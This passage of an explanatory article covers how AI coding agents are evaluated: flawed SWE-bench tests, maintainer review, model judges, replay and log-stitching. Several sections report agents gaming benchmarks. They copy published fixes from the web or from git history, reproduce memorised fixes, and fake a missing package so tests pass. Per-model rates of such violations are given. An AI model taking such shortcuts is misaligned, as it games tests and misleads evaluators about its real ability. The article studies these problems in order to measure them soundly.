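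- *Low-coverage tests* let incomplete work pass, as with the cache that saves nothing.
- *Misleading prompts* ask for the wrong thing. The Decoder cites a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the pipeline. The gap is understandable because missing tests, unlike overly strict ones, don't cause failures that can be investigated.

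Other audits reached different totals. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to rate the quality of the tests and kept only 461 of the 731 tasks. Scale AI repaired or retired 480 tasks for version 2, but 228 of those repairs mainly fixed the grading setup or added facts about the environment, such as the lack of a network. OpenAI's total could be too low, because neither of its reviews covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

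### Why a flaw rate can't be subtracted from a score

OpenAI's estimate counts 30% of the tasks, or about 219, as broken, but not all of these are impossible to pass. The best model had already scored 80.3%, failing about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 of those counted as broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, the agent may have guessed an unstated requirement from nearby code, remembered the human fix or looked it up.

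Let s be the share of attempts that are really correct, α the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and β the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The reported score is

s(1 − α) + (1 − s)β

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro and found that its tests rejected 24% of correct solutions (α) and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones (β), according to VentureBeat. At those rates, an agent that is right half the time would score 42%, and one that is right 10% of the time would score 15%. The errors cancel out for an agent that is right about 26% of the time, while weaker agents would score too high and stronger ones too low. A true ten-point lead would shrink to 6.75 points.

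In practice, α and β differ between agents. If α were 24% for every agent, no score could exceed 76%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. An agent that copies the human fix, for example, passes even the strictest test. The flaws can therefore change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores, and applying the same correction to every score would not fix the leaderboard.

Evaluators have to fix flawed tasks and run the models again. Scale AI hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the tasks that its audits had flagged. They added missing requirements to the instructions without loosening the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. Most tasks with faulty tests were removed from the benchmark, which now has 642 tasks.

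On this version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%. The instructions were repaired for 27 tasks. Before the repair, no configuration tried had solved any of 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Repairs to the grader also helped, because the old one couldn't install its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test data, which caused 44 trials to fail. Since the release also drops 89 tasks and uses newer models, the difference between 80.3% and 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of the flaws alone.

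DeepSWE avoids some of these problems by not reusing old fixes. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as newly written, each with a handwritten grader that checks what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

### Review by people

A project may refuse a patch that passes sound tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing tests and being accepted. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The study covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

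METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood when someone reported the problem. The maintainers reviewed it as they would in normal work, but METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The main analysis counted every change that failed the hidden tests as rejected. In a small check of that assumption, the maintainers found valid work among the failures on only one of 27 tasks.

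Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and they accepted 68%. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate that sound changes could reach under these conditions and divided every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. All the human fixes pass the hidden tests, so test scores need no adjustment.

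The acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points lower (standard error 2.7) after it. These figures imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% when adjusted. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes, and METR's error margin leaves out the uncertainty in that number. With only 47 fixes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. Even with a gap of about 16 points, the test scores are well above the share of fixes the maintainers would accept.

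Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to solve the reported problem. Better tests could have caught the last two kinds of mistake. The quality problems included wordy code and code that ignored the project's conventions, which the hidden tests were never meant to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Later Claude models made fewer such errors and wrote better-quality code, while GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

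Even when METR also counted changes that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were roughly half the test scores, so strictness about minor details doesn't explain the result. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own.

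The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, all the patches came from one harness, and the maintainers covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a review. The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. It suggests that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance may partly explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its earlier trial. The evidence that acceptance is also improving more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but among models that were the best available when released it was only 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1.

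### Judgement by another model

Human review is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the judge. They give it the task, written criteria for success and a record of the attempt, sometimes with a list of changes to the database. The judge returns a verdict, usually with reasons. This works for criteria that no simple test can check, such as whether a customer got a helpful answer.

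Judging an agent's result is easier than judging its steps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study in which judges caught only 45% of the faults in an agent's steps when the final answer was correct. In its own experiment on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again but agreed with the benchmark's own grader only 56.2% of the time. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, but the low agreement doesn't prove that this one was, because the benchmark's grader may also be wrong. Evaluators need human verdicts to check both.

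*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives a good example of how to check a judge. Three experts labelled 100 randomly chosen trials, 20 from each of five configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the judge. If they had known more, a disagreement could have come from the judge's missing information instead of poor judgement.

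The simplest result of such a check is the share of cases on which the judge and the people agree, but this can mislead when nearly every case has the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random but in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people labelled 39 successful trials as legitimate or not. They agreed on 34, or 87%, but chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, so kappa was only 0.25.

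How well judges do depends on the question. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 narrow decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human labels, so there was little left to improve except the judge's consistency. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 cases. The judges were reliable on limited questions, such as whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have, but struggled to decide whether it had followed all its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

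### Passing by a route the test did not intend

A patch can work without demonstrating the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. This is a particular risk for benchmarks built from old public bugs, because the fixes are already online. In the early trials of Liu and Han's harness study, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their trials.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a similar audit at Cursor, which makes a coding product. An AI auditor read 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without being told which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the container still included. Overall, 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the answer.

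Agents sometimes work out from the environment that an answer exists. In one task, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug in the program jq because the container held a copy in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and began searching for the fix.

Cursor then removed the version history and blocked the network except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Scores measured with open access would therefore have exaggerated Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6. Cursor measured only the combined effect, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

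An agent can legitimately look up a fix, just as a developer would be right to use a repair that someone else had already made. Jain points out that some tests should allow this. The score is misleading only when readers take it as a measure of the agent's ability to work out the repair on its own.

Blocking the network doesn't stop an agent from using a remembered fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had added it. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* trials, some agents couldn't download a software package because the network was closed, so they built a fake one outside the patch. The tests passed in the agent's own container but failed when the evaluators applied the patch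 to a clean copy.

### What the logs add to a pass rate

A copied fix can pass hidden tests just as an original one can, but the log of the agent's commands often shows that it was copied. HAL's researchers inspected logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Luo and colleagues inspected logs on a larger scale, covering 3,810 successful trials from five benchmarks. They call a success *unearned* if it doesn't reflect a real solution to the intended task. They call it a *violation* only if the log also shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade.

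A program first scans each log for warning signs, such as commands that search the version history. A model judge then reads the log and decides whether the success was legitimate, and a second judge tries to overturn that verdict. If they disagree, another model decides. A success counts as legitimate unless there is evidence against it. The team compared models from the same company on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of them had passed, and compared newer models separately.

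| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rise steeply and then fall sharply in the newest models. A model that stops copying a fix may fail the task, and failed tasks drop out of the comparison. This explains only a little of the fall, because Fable 5's rate was 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Differences in access could explain more, since the team used existing records and didn't ensure that every model could reach the web and the version history. The team therefore doesn't attribute the fall to better behaviour.

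The judges' accuracy is also less certain than it looks. They matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where two people had agreed on a more detailed set of labels, but the test left out the eight cases where people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. And if the model remembered a fix, the log may contain no trace of that.

Logs of failed attempts can also reveal flawed tasks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a judge read the failures of four configurations to determine whether the agent or the task was at fault. It flagged 39 tasks that a review of the instructions and tests had missed, because some flaws appear only when a capable agent submits a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

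An evaluator who finds unearned successes can't simply subtract them, because the agent might have solved those tasks properly if it had needed to. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's audit. Counting only the fixes it worked out itself would lower that to about 32%, but it scored 73.0% once the answers were out of reach. In Scale AI's tests, a model copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after Scale AI blocked GitHub. To learn what an agent can do without a shortcut, the evaluator has to block the shortcut, run the agent again and read the new logs. The logs need checking because the agent may find another shortcut. After Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden test, the agent found another copy elsewhere in the container on a new attempt.

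## Replaying a recorded run

Evaluators replay a run to find out how it would have gone if something had been different, which they can't learn from the log alone. The meaning of the result depends on how much of the original situation they recreate, and omissions are easy to miss.

### Four procedures called replay

Suppose an agent took 30 steps on the Astropy task and failed because it edited the wrong file at step 12. An evaluator could do four different things with the record of this run, and researchers call all of them replay.

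The simplest kind of replay reruns the task from the container's starting state. Only the task, the configuration and the starting environment stay fixed, so the agent's actions may differ from the recorded ones as early as the first step. If the evaluator changes the model or the harness, the rerun becomes a comparison of configurations.

A tester can also leave the model out and rerun the 30 recorded commands in a fresh container. Since the actions are the same, any difference in the outputs or the final files must come from the environment. This tests whether two copies of the environment behave alike, but it provides no new information about the agent.

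In *branching*, the evaluator restores the run to the moment before step 12 and lets an agent continue from there for real. Everything before that step stays fixed, so the evaluator can compare different actions, prompts or models from the same situation. Chance still affects what follows, so the comparison needs a baseline. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can repair another agent's failure by replacing one action. The agent continues five times after the replacement and five times after its original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates, so that the model doesn't get credit for lucky recoveries.

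Finally, the evaluator can play back the recorded model calls to test the computers that serve the model, comparing the speed and cost of different setups. The text going into and out of the model can stay fixed, and no tools need to run.

### Returning to a chosen step

Evaluators can get back to step 12 in several ways. Canale and Soulis re-execute the earlier actions and check that every output matches the record byte for byte. This works because their simulated back office always responds to the same actions in the same way.

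*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded replies instead. Its tool, SymTrace, restarts the agent software and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded reply; otherwise it stops. This reproduces the replies the agent received but not the effects of its actions. If an early step created a customer account, the agent again receives the message that the account exists, but the database won't contain it unless the evaluator restores it separately.

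A third method is to save snapshots during the original run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and workspace files each time the model is about to make a decision. Returning to a snapshot restores both, but it can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service.

Restoring the earlier steps of a run exactly doesn't guarantee the same ending. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems doing web tasks. SymTrace reproduced the steps before the failure exactly, and the same failure then recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. In most cases only two or three recorded steps came before the failure, so there was little to restore. When there were nine or more steps, the advantage over reruns grew to 26 percentage points. Some of the remaining variation came from the live web. In one case,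 Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests.

An evaluator can also choose which parts of a recorded run to execute again. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, use this to test changes to an agent's code. In one of their six incidents, an agent that was asked for a trade of about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Their test replays the model's recorded order but runs the new version of the trading tool, to see whether it blocks the sale. If every call returned its recorded result, the new code would never run, and the test would report the same bad sale even if the tool had been fixed. Chawla and Koul confirmed this by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Tests that ran the tools detected 51 of the changes, including every one that let the unsafe action through, while tests that only played back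 recorded results detected none. The six incidents are small and use simulated replies instead of a real model.

### What the record has to contain

The necessary contents depend on what the evaluator wants to do.

| Purpose | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Rerun from the start | Task, starting environment, prompts, tool definitions, model version and settings, parsing and stopping rules |
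| Re-execute the actions | Starting environment, software versions, every action with its arguments and order, clock and random-number settings, and the original outputs and final state for comparison |
| Restore to a chosen step | Everything the agent had seen by then, all earlier model replies and tool results in order, and a way to restore files, databases, outside services and hidden program state |
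| Play back model calls | Exact input and output tokens, which calls had to wait for which, and how long each tool took |

Many existing records lack enough detail for these purposes. In *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) point out that some public traces leave out the text of the requests, so nobody can resend them. A record can also be wrong. The logs that Khatchadourian (2026) analysed in *Replayable Financial Agents* list a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, but the harness never sent that setting, so an evaluator who relied on the logs would try to reproduce the wrong configuration.

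### How closely two runs match

Two attempts can reach the same decision in different ways, so an evaluator who reports that they "match" has to specify what was compared. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels of matching. The table shows results at each level for Claude Sonnet 4 on two financial tasks, investigating suspicious transactions and handling faulty data. Each percentage is the share of 50 cases in which all three trials matched.

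| What must be the same | A difference this can reveal | Transactions | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A different verdict on the same case | 82% | 84% |
| Which tools the agent used | A lookup that only one trial made | 100% | 56% |
| Order of tools, including repeats | A lookup made twice or at another point | 44% | 26% |
| Order and arguments | The same lookup for a different customer | No data | No data |
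| Order, arguments and results | A different reply to the same request | No data | No data |

Two runs that call tools in the same order also use the same tools, but neither match guarantees the same decision. In three transaction cases, the model GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order in every trial but reached different decisions.

The difference between levels can matter in practice. In one case, a data record contained a negative trade price. Sonnet decided to quarantine the record in all three trials, but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first. Someone who needs a human to see every such case would consider these trials different, but someone who only wants to keep bad prices out of the database might not.

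The full experiment covers 2,957 trials from 12 pairings of model and task, all with invented cases and simulated tools. Its figures need some care. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default, so some matching decisions may not be the model's own. Models that ran on local computers also had eight trials per case, while the others had three, and more trials give more chances to disagree. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent trials all agree is

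0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three trials and 43% for eight.

A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), recorded the arguments too. It measured the share of three trials that gave the most common result, so even three different results score 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95% for decisions, 69% for the order of tools and 52% when the arguments also had to match. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94%, 67% and 45%. Some of the differences in arguments are only in the wording of a free-text field, but others affect the evidence the agent retrieves. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same tools in the same order in all three trials, but in one trial it used a different term to search for earlier fixes. That search found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

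High agreement also doesn't show that the record is complete. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a case, the records still agreed perfectly.

### An audit of 71 failed runs

The level of matching can also determine which recorded runs count as replayable. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, music, payments and other everyday tasks. They re-executed the code from all 71 failures in a set of 147 recorded GPT-4o runs, without calling a model.

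The audit focused on random numbers, which a program draws from a sequence fixed by a starting value called the seed. In one setup, Liu and Lu used the declared settings, including a seed of 123. In the other, they also reset the random-number generator to that seed before every step. They replayed each run twice in each setup, 284 attempts in all, and counted a run as matching only if both attempts matched.

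| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and success verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring the format of error messages | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and success verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Success verdict alone | 70 | 70 |

*Matching runs out of 71. The verdict includes the numbers of tests passed and failed. One run never finished within its limits, so its final state is unknown.*

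Most of the gap between 42 and 68 comes from login tokens, the strings of characters that prove a user has logged in. AppWorld gives each token a random expiry time, so a different random number changes the string and the printed output no longer matches. This was the first mismatch in 25 of the 29 runs that failed the strictest check under the declared settings. When Liu and Lu let those 25 continue, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other was the unfinished run. The remaining four of the 29 printed the right text but left different data in the phone app.

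It would therefore be wrong to say that 29 replays ended in the wrong state. But ignoring the printed text is safe only because the recorded code runs regardless of what is printed. A live agent reads the output and might respond to a difference.

The choice of check also affects which tasks remain in a study. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strictest check, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more logins did. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed. A researcher who kept only the passing runs would be left mostly with short, simple tasks. When the generator is reset, 18 of the 20 runs that used several apps pass. Liu and Lu didn't test whether this selection would change the results of a debugging study.

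Running AppWorld's success checker before exporting a run's final state can make the export read from the wrong database. Exporting after grading would have cut the strict matches from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, even though the original data was intact. In the setup with resets, all ten affected runs matched again when the researchers exported from the original database. An evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the final state before grading.

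### Two states that look identical

Two restored states can pass the strictest check and still behave differently afterward. One run with 65 steps and 20 logins passed in both setups, and the two databases had identical contents. Liu and Lu then made the same extra call in both copies, asking the music app to send a password-reset code to a fixed email address. Both copies printed the same reply, but they stored different data for the user's account and the email.

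The cause was the random-number generator, which had reached a different point in each copy. Let s be the state that the check compares, r the hidden state of the generator, a the next call, and F(s, r, a) the state after it. The check establishes that s = s′, but if r ≠ r′ and the call uses a random number, it is still possible that

F(s, r, a) ≠ F(s′, r′, a)

When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same seed just before the call, the difference disappeared.

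Two different reset codes can both be valid, so this difference may be harmless. A second test on the same run had a more serious result. Resetting the generator before every step had made all 20 logins in one copy produce the same token, while the other copy had 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to create a playlist with the first one. The first token still worked in the copy with 20 tokens, but in the copy with only one, logging out had cancelled it, so the app refused the request. An agent taking the same actions from both states could therefore succeed in one and fail in the other.

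Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with each other could not reveal the error because all five had started from the same wrong point in the random sequence. Saving the random number generator's position along with the state removed every difference. The script retried each tool until it worked, so the final grade never changed, and checking only the grades would also have missed the problem.

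Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers first restore a run with nothing changed and report how often it continues like the original. If the model runs on a company's servers, an exact match may be impossible even then, because of the same rounding differences that make ordinary reruns differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often the replayed actions match instead of assuming that they do. Researchers can also run several continuations and compare their success rates.

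Nobody knows how common such hidden differences are. The audit covers runs from one model on one old version of AppWorld, and a check of 12 cases from another benchmark found none.

### Playing back model calls to measure speed

Replay is more reliable when it is used only to measure how fast a system does a fixed piece of work. If a company changes its serving software and reruns an agent to see whether it is faster, a shorter time may only mean that the agent took fewer steps. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 50 times on each of two coding tasks at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the total time was 26% of the mean on an Astropy task and 115% on a SymPy task, where 31 of the 50 attempts got stuck in unproductive loops.

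AgentReplay reduces this variation by making the model's output match the recorded run. The model does its normal computation for each token, but the software replaces the model's output with the recorded token. Instead of making each tool call, the software waits for as long as the original call took. This reduced the standard deviation to 0.7% and 1.3% of the mean.

A replay needs the recorded text, not just text of the same length, because a server can reuse earlier work when a new prompt begins with text it has already processed. The text also affects which parts of the model do the work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised parts, called experts, in each layer. With random text of the recorded length, the 32 busiest experts handled 78% of the work of reading prompts, but the same experts handled 14% with the real text. In one test that kept half the experts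 in slower memory, generation took 63% as long with the random text as with the real text, so a company testing with random text would have overestimated the speed.

Replaying recorded decisions makes the timing fair, but it also removes all evidence about how the model would behave. Pan and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V4-Pro completing 132 turns on the SymPy task, then replayed the run with the smaller Qwen model. The replay took 261 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about one second. Qwen made none of the decisions, so this doesn't show that it could do the task. If compressing a model damaged its judgement, AgentReplay would replace every bad choice with the recorded good one, and the compressed model might simply look faster. Pan and colleagues say that testing quality requires live runs.

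Conclusions about speed and cost also apply only to work similar to what was recorded. Gretz and colleagues, who tested serving setups while rolling out four large models, found that recordings of real agents on benchmark tasks gave about 60% of the throughput that public traces had suggested. The best number of simultaneous sessions was also about half as large, so a company that planned its hardware around the public traces would have bought too little.

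## Replay when the new agent acts differently

Playing back recorded decisions is enough to measure speed, but a developer who changes the model or the prompt wants to know whether the decisions get better. Running the changed agent would show this, but it would require new model calls. *Log-stitching* avoids those calls by predicting the changed agent's result from pieces of old records.

Replay is common in research on routers, programs that send each request to one of several language models, usually the cheapest one that can handle it. A benchmark for routers can put every question to every model once and store the answers. To score a router, the evaluator looks up the answer from whichever model the router picked. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) explains that this is sound for single questions because the question stays the same whichever model the router chooses. With 1,000 questions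 and four models, 4,000 stored answers can score any number of routers. Each stored answer is only one sample of what the model might have written, so the scores are still subject to random variation between runs.

Some routers now choose a model at every step of an agent's run. Two models and 30 steps give about a billion possible sequences of choices, which is far too many to record. One shortcut is to reuse the records of a few complete runs.

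### What log-stitching assumes

Take the failed 30-step run on the Astropy task, and suppose that model A made it. An evaluator wants to know what would have happened if model B had taken over at step 12. To answer from records alone, the evaluator has to assume four things:

1. *Steps 1 to 11 would have been the same.* This is true, because the switch comes later.
2. *B's records contain the action it would take at step 12.* B may have a recorded run on the same task, but B took its own first 11 steps there. Its twelfth action responds to a different conversation and possibly to different files.
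3. *The output recorded after A's action is the output that B would have seen.* This holds only if B's action has the same effect. If A opened a file and B ran the tests, the record holds the contents of the file, and B needs the test results.
4. *The recorded ending, either A's or the one from B's own run, is how the mixed run would have ended.* This requires the two assumptions about actions and outputs to hold at every remaining step, or their errors to make no difference to the result.

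In the notation for the agent's loop, the evaluator needs a draw from T(· | eₜ, a′ₜ), the environment's response to the new action, but the record contains only one draw from T(· | eₜ, aₜ), its response to the old action. This problem is more likely in longer runs. If B had a 90% chance of repeating A's action at each step, the record would still apply after 20 steps only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

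Some recorded outputs are still valid when an agent makes its calls in a different order. Reading a file usually changes nothing, so its contents are the same whether the agent opens it at step 5 or step 9. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that call outside tools, therefore allows extra calls and some changes of order, and returns a stored result whenever a call is close enough to a recorded one. A call with no recorded counterpart gets an error, so an agent that relies on such calls fails even if its approach would have worked with live tools. *DynamicMCPBench* accepts this limitation because live tools would make scores depend on the day of the test. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it penalises agents that act differently from the one recorded.

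Single-question scoring can go wrong inside a longer run, and this has been measured in search agents. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model that reads only this passage can't answer the question, so the passage would be rated useless under the usual scoring. But the agent needed the name for its next search, which found the party.

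The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and had the agent continue from that point. Across 23,322 documents, the rank correlation between a document's usefulness on its own and the effect of deleting it was −0.026, which is practically zero. About 36% of the documents helped the run but did not help a model that read them on their own. The result may slightly understate the relationship, because the researchers relied on a temperature of 0 to keep runs repeatable, and any remaining noise would pull the correlation towards zero.

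### Switching models in the middle of a run

*The Replay Gap*, published in August 2026, tests log-stitching against real continuations. Gonuguntla ran mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B at temperature 0. After one model completed a run, Gonuguntla branched from it 30% and 70% of the way through. For each branch, the software started a fresh container, re-executed the recorded commands, gave the next model the recorded conversation and let it work to the end.

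Two branches started from each point. One switched to the other model, while the control branch kept the original model to show how much would have changed by chance.

The restored containers seem to have been accurate. All but one of the 11,702 re-executed commands ended with the same exit code as before. An exit code shows little more than whether a command succeeded, so undetected differences could remain, but they would affect both branches alike.

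Gonuguntla ran six sweeps of 30 tasks each, three from a small model to a large one and three from large to small. In each direction, one sweep covered tasks of all difficulties, one covered easy tasks, and one covered easy tasks with a reminder about the step limit. The sweeps produced 717 branches that could be scored. A recorded step counts as valid if it comes before the first command that differs.

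| Switch | Branch point | Valid, same model | Valid, other model | Commands changed, same model | Commands changed, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Small to large | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Large to small | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Large to small | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% | 0.16 | 0.61 |

*"Commands changed" is an edit distance, from 0 for identical sequences of commands to 1 for entirely different ones.*

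After an early switch, only 3 to 8% of the recorded steps still applied. About three quarters of those branches differed at the first command, compared with 35% of the small model's control branches and 6% of the large model's. More of the recorded steps still applied after later switches, perhaps because the new model took over work that was nearly complete.

The controls also show that, on some servers, an old record can't predict the behavior of even the agent that made it. When the small model continued its own run from the early point, only 27% of the record stayed valid. Gonuguntla attributes this to the compressed number format the server used for that model, since the large model ran in another format and repeated its own run much more closely.

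The records probably still hold more information than these percentages indicate, because the comparison requires identical commands. If the old model printed a file with `cat` and the new one with `sed`, everything afterwards counts as invalid, even though both models may have read the same lines.

### Predicting whether the switched run succeeds

A replay with an invalid middle can still predict the ending correctly, since two agents can fix the same bug by different routes. Gonuguntla therefore tested a simple log-stitching rule, which predicts that a switched run will end the same way as the new model's own complete run on that task. The rule was right for 351 of 356 switched runs. But almost every run failed, so always predicting failure would have been right for 353.

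In five branches, either the log-stitching prediction or the real result was a success. Log-stitching was wrong on all five, missing three real successes and predicting two that never happened. Its predicted patches were also unlike the real ones, scoring 0.00 to 0.11 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A model's recorded patch was closer to the patch from that same model's control branch, scoring 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

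The outcome also differed from the original run in five of the switched branches and in none of the 359 controls. This is weak evidence that switching affects outcomes. If switching made no difference, all five changes would fall among the switched branches about 3% of the time, but they come from only three tasks, and for three independent cases the chance is one in eight.

The experiment was also limited to one harness and two small models from one family. The models ran in different number formats, so comparing them partly means comparing serving setups. Each run could have at most 28,000 tokens of conversation and 50 steps, and the original runs solved 0 to 3% of their tasks. Gonuguntla doesn't claim that any published benchmark uses exactly this stitching rule, or that log-stitching has ranked real routers wrongly.

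The rule might look better with stronger models. If A and B each solve a task nearly every time, a run that passes from one to the other will probably solve it too, so the records will predict success correctly. A router's developer would still learn very little from this, because the choice of model hardly matters on such tasks. Predictions are useful when one model would fail and the other might still complete the task, and there the outcome depends on what the second model does with the first one's half-finished work. All five predictions made from the records in these cases were wrong. A stronger reason than this count to expect such errors is that no record contains the second model's response to that work.

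### Reweighting old records

Statisticians have a more careful way to use old records, called *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from runs made under an old one. A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's probability of taking each action after a given history. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the new agent would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

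Suppose an old customer-service agent issues a refund in half of its cases and transfers the other half to a person. Refunds succeed 90% of the time and transfers 50%, so the agent succeeds in 70% of cases. A new agent would issue refunds in 80% of cases and transfer the rest. An evaluator can estimate its success rate without running it by giving each old refund a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each old transfer a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 82%, which is the new agent's true success rate if the cases and the results of each action stay the same.

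For a run of T steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ), for t = 1 to T

Here aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ is the history before it, and π gives each agent's probability of taking that action. The environment's own probabilities don't appear because they are the same for both agents and cancel. If Rᵢ is the score of recorded run i, the estimate for the new agent is

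(1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ

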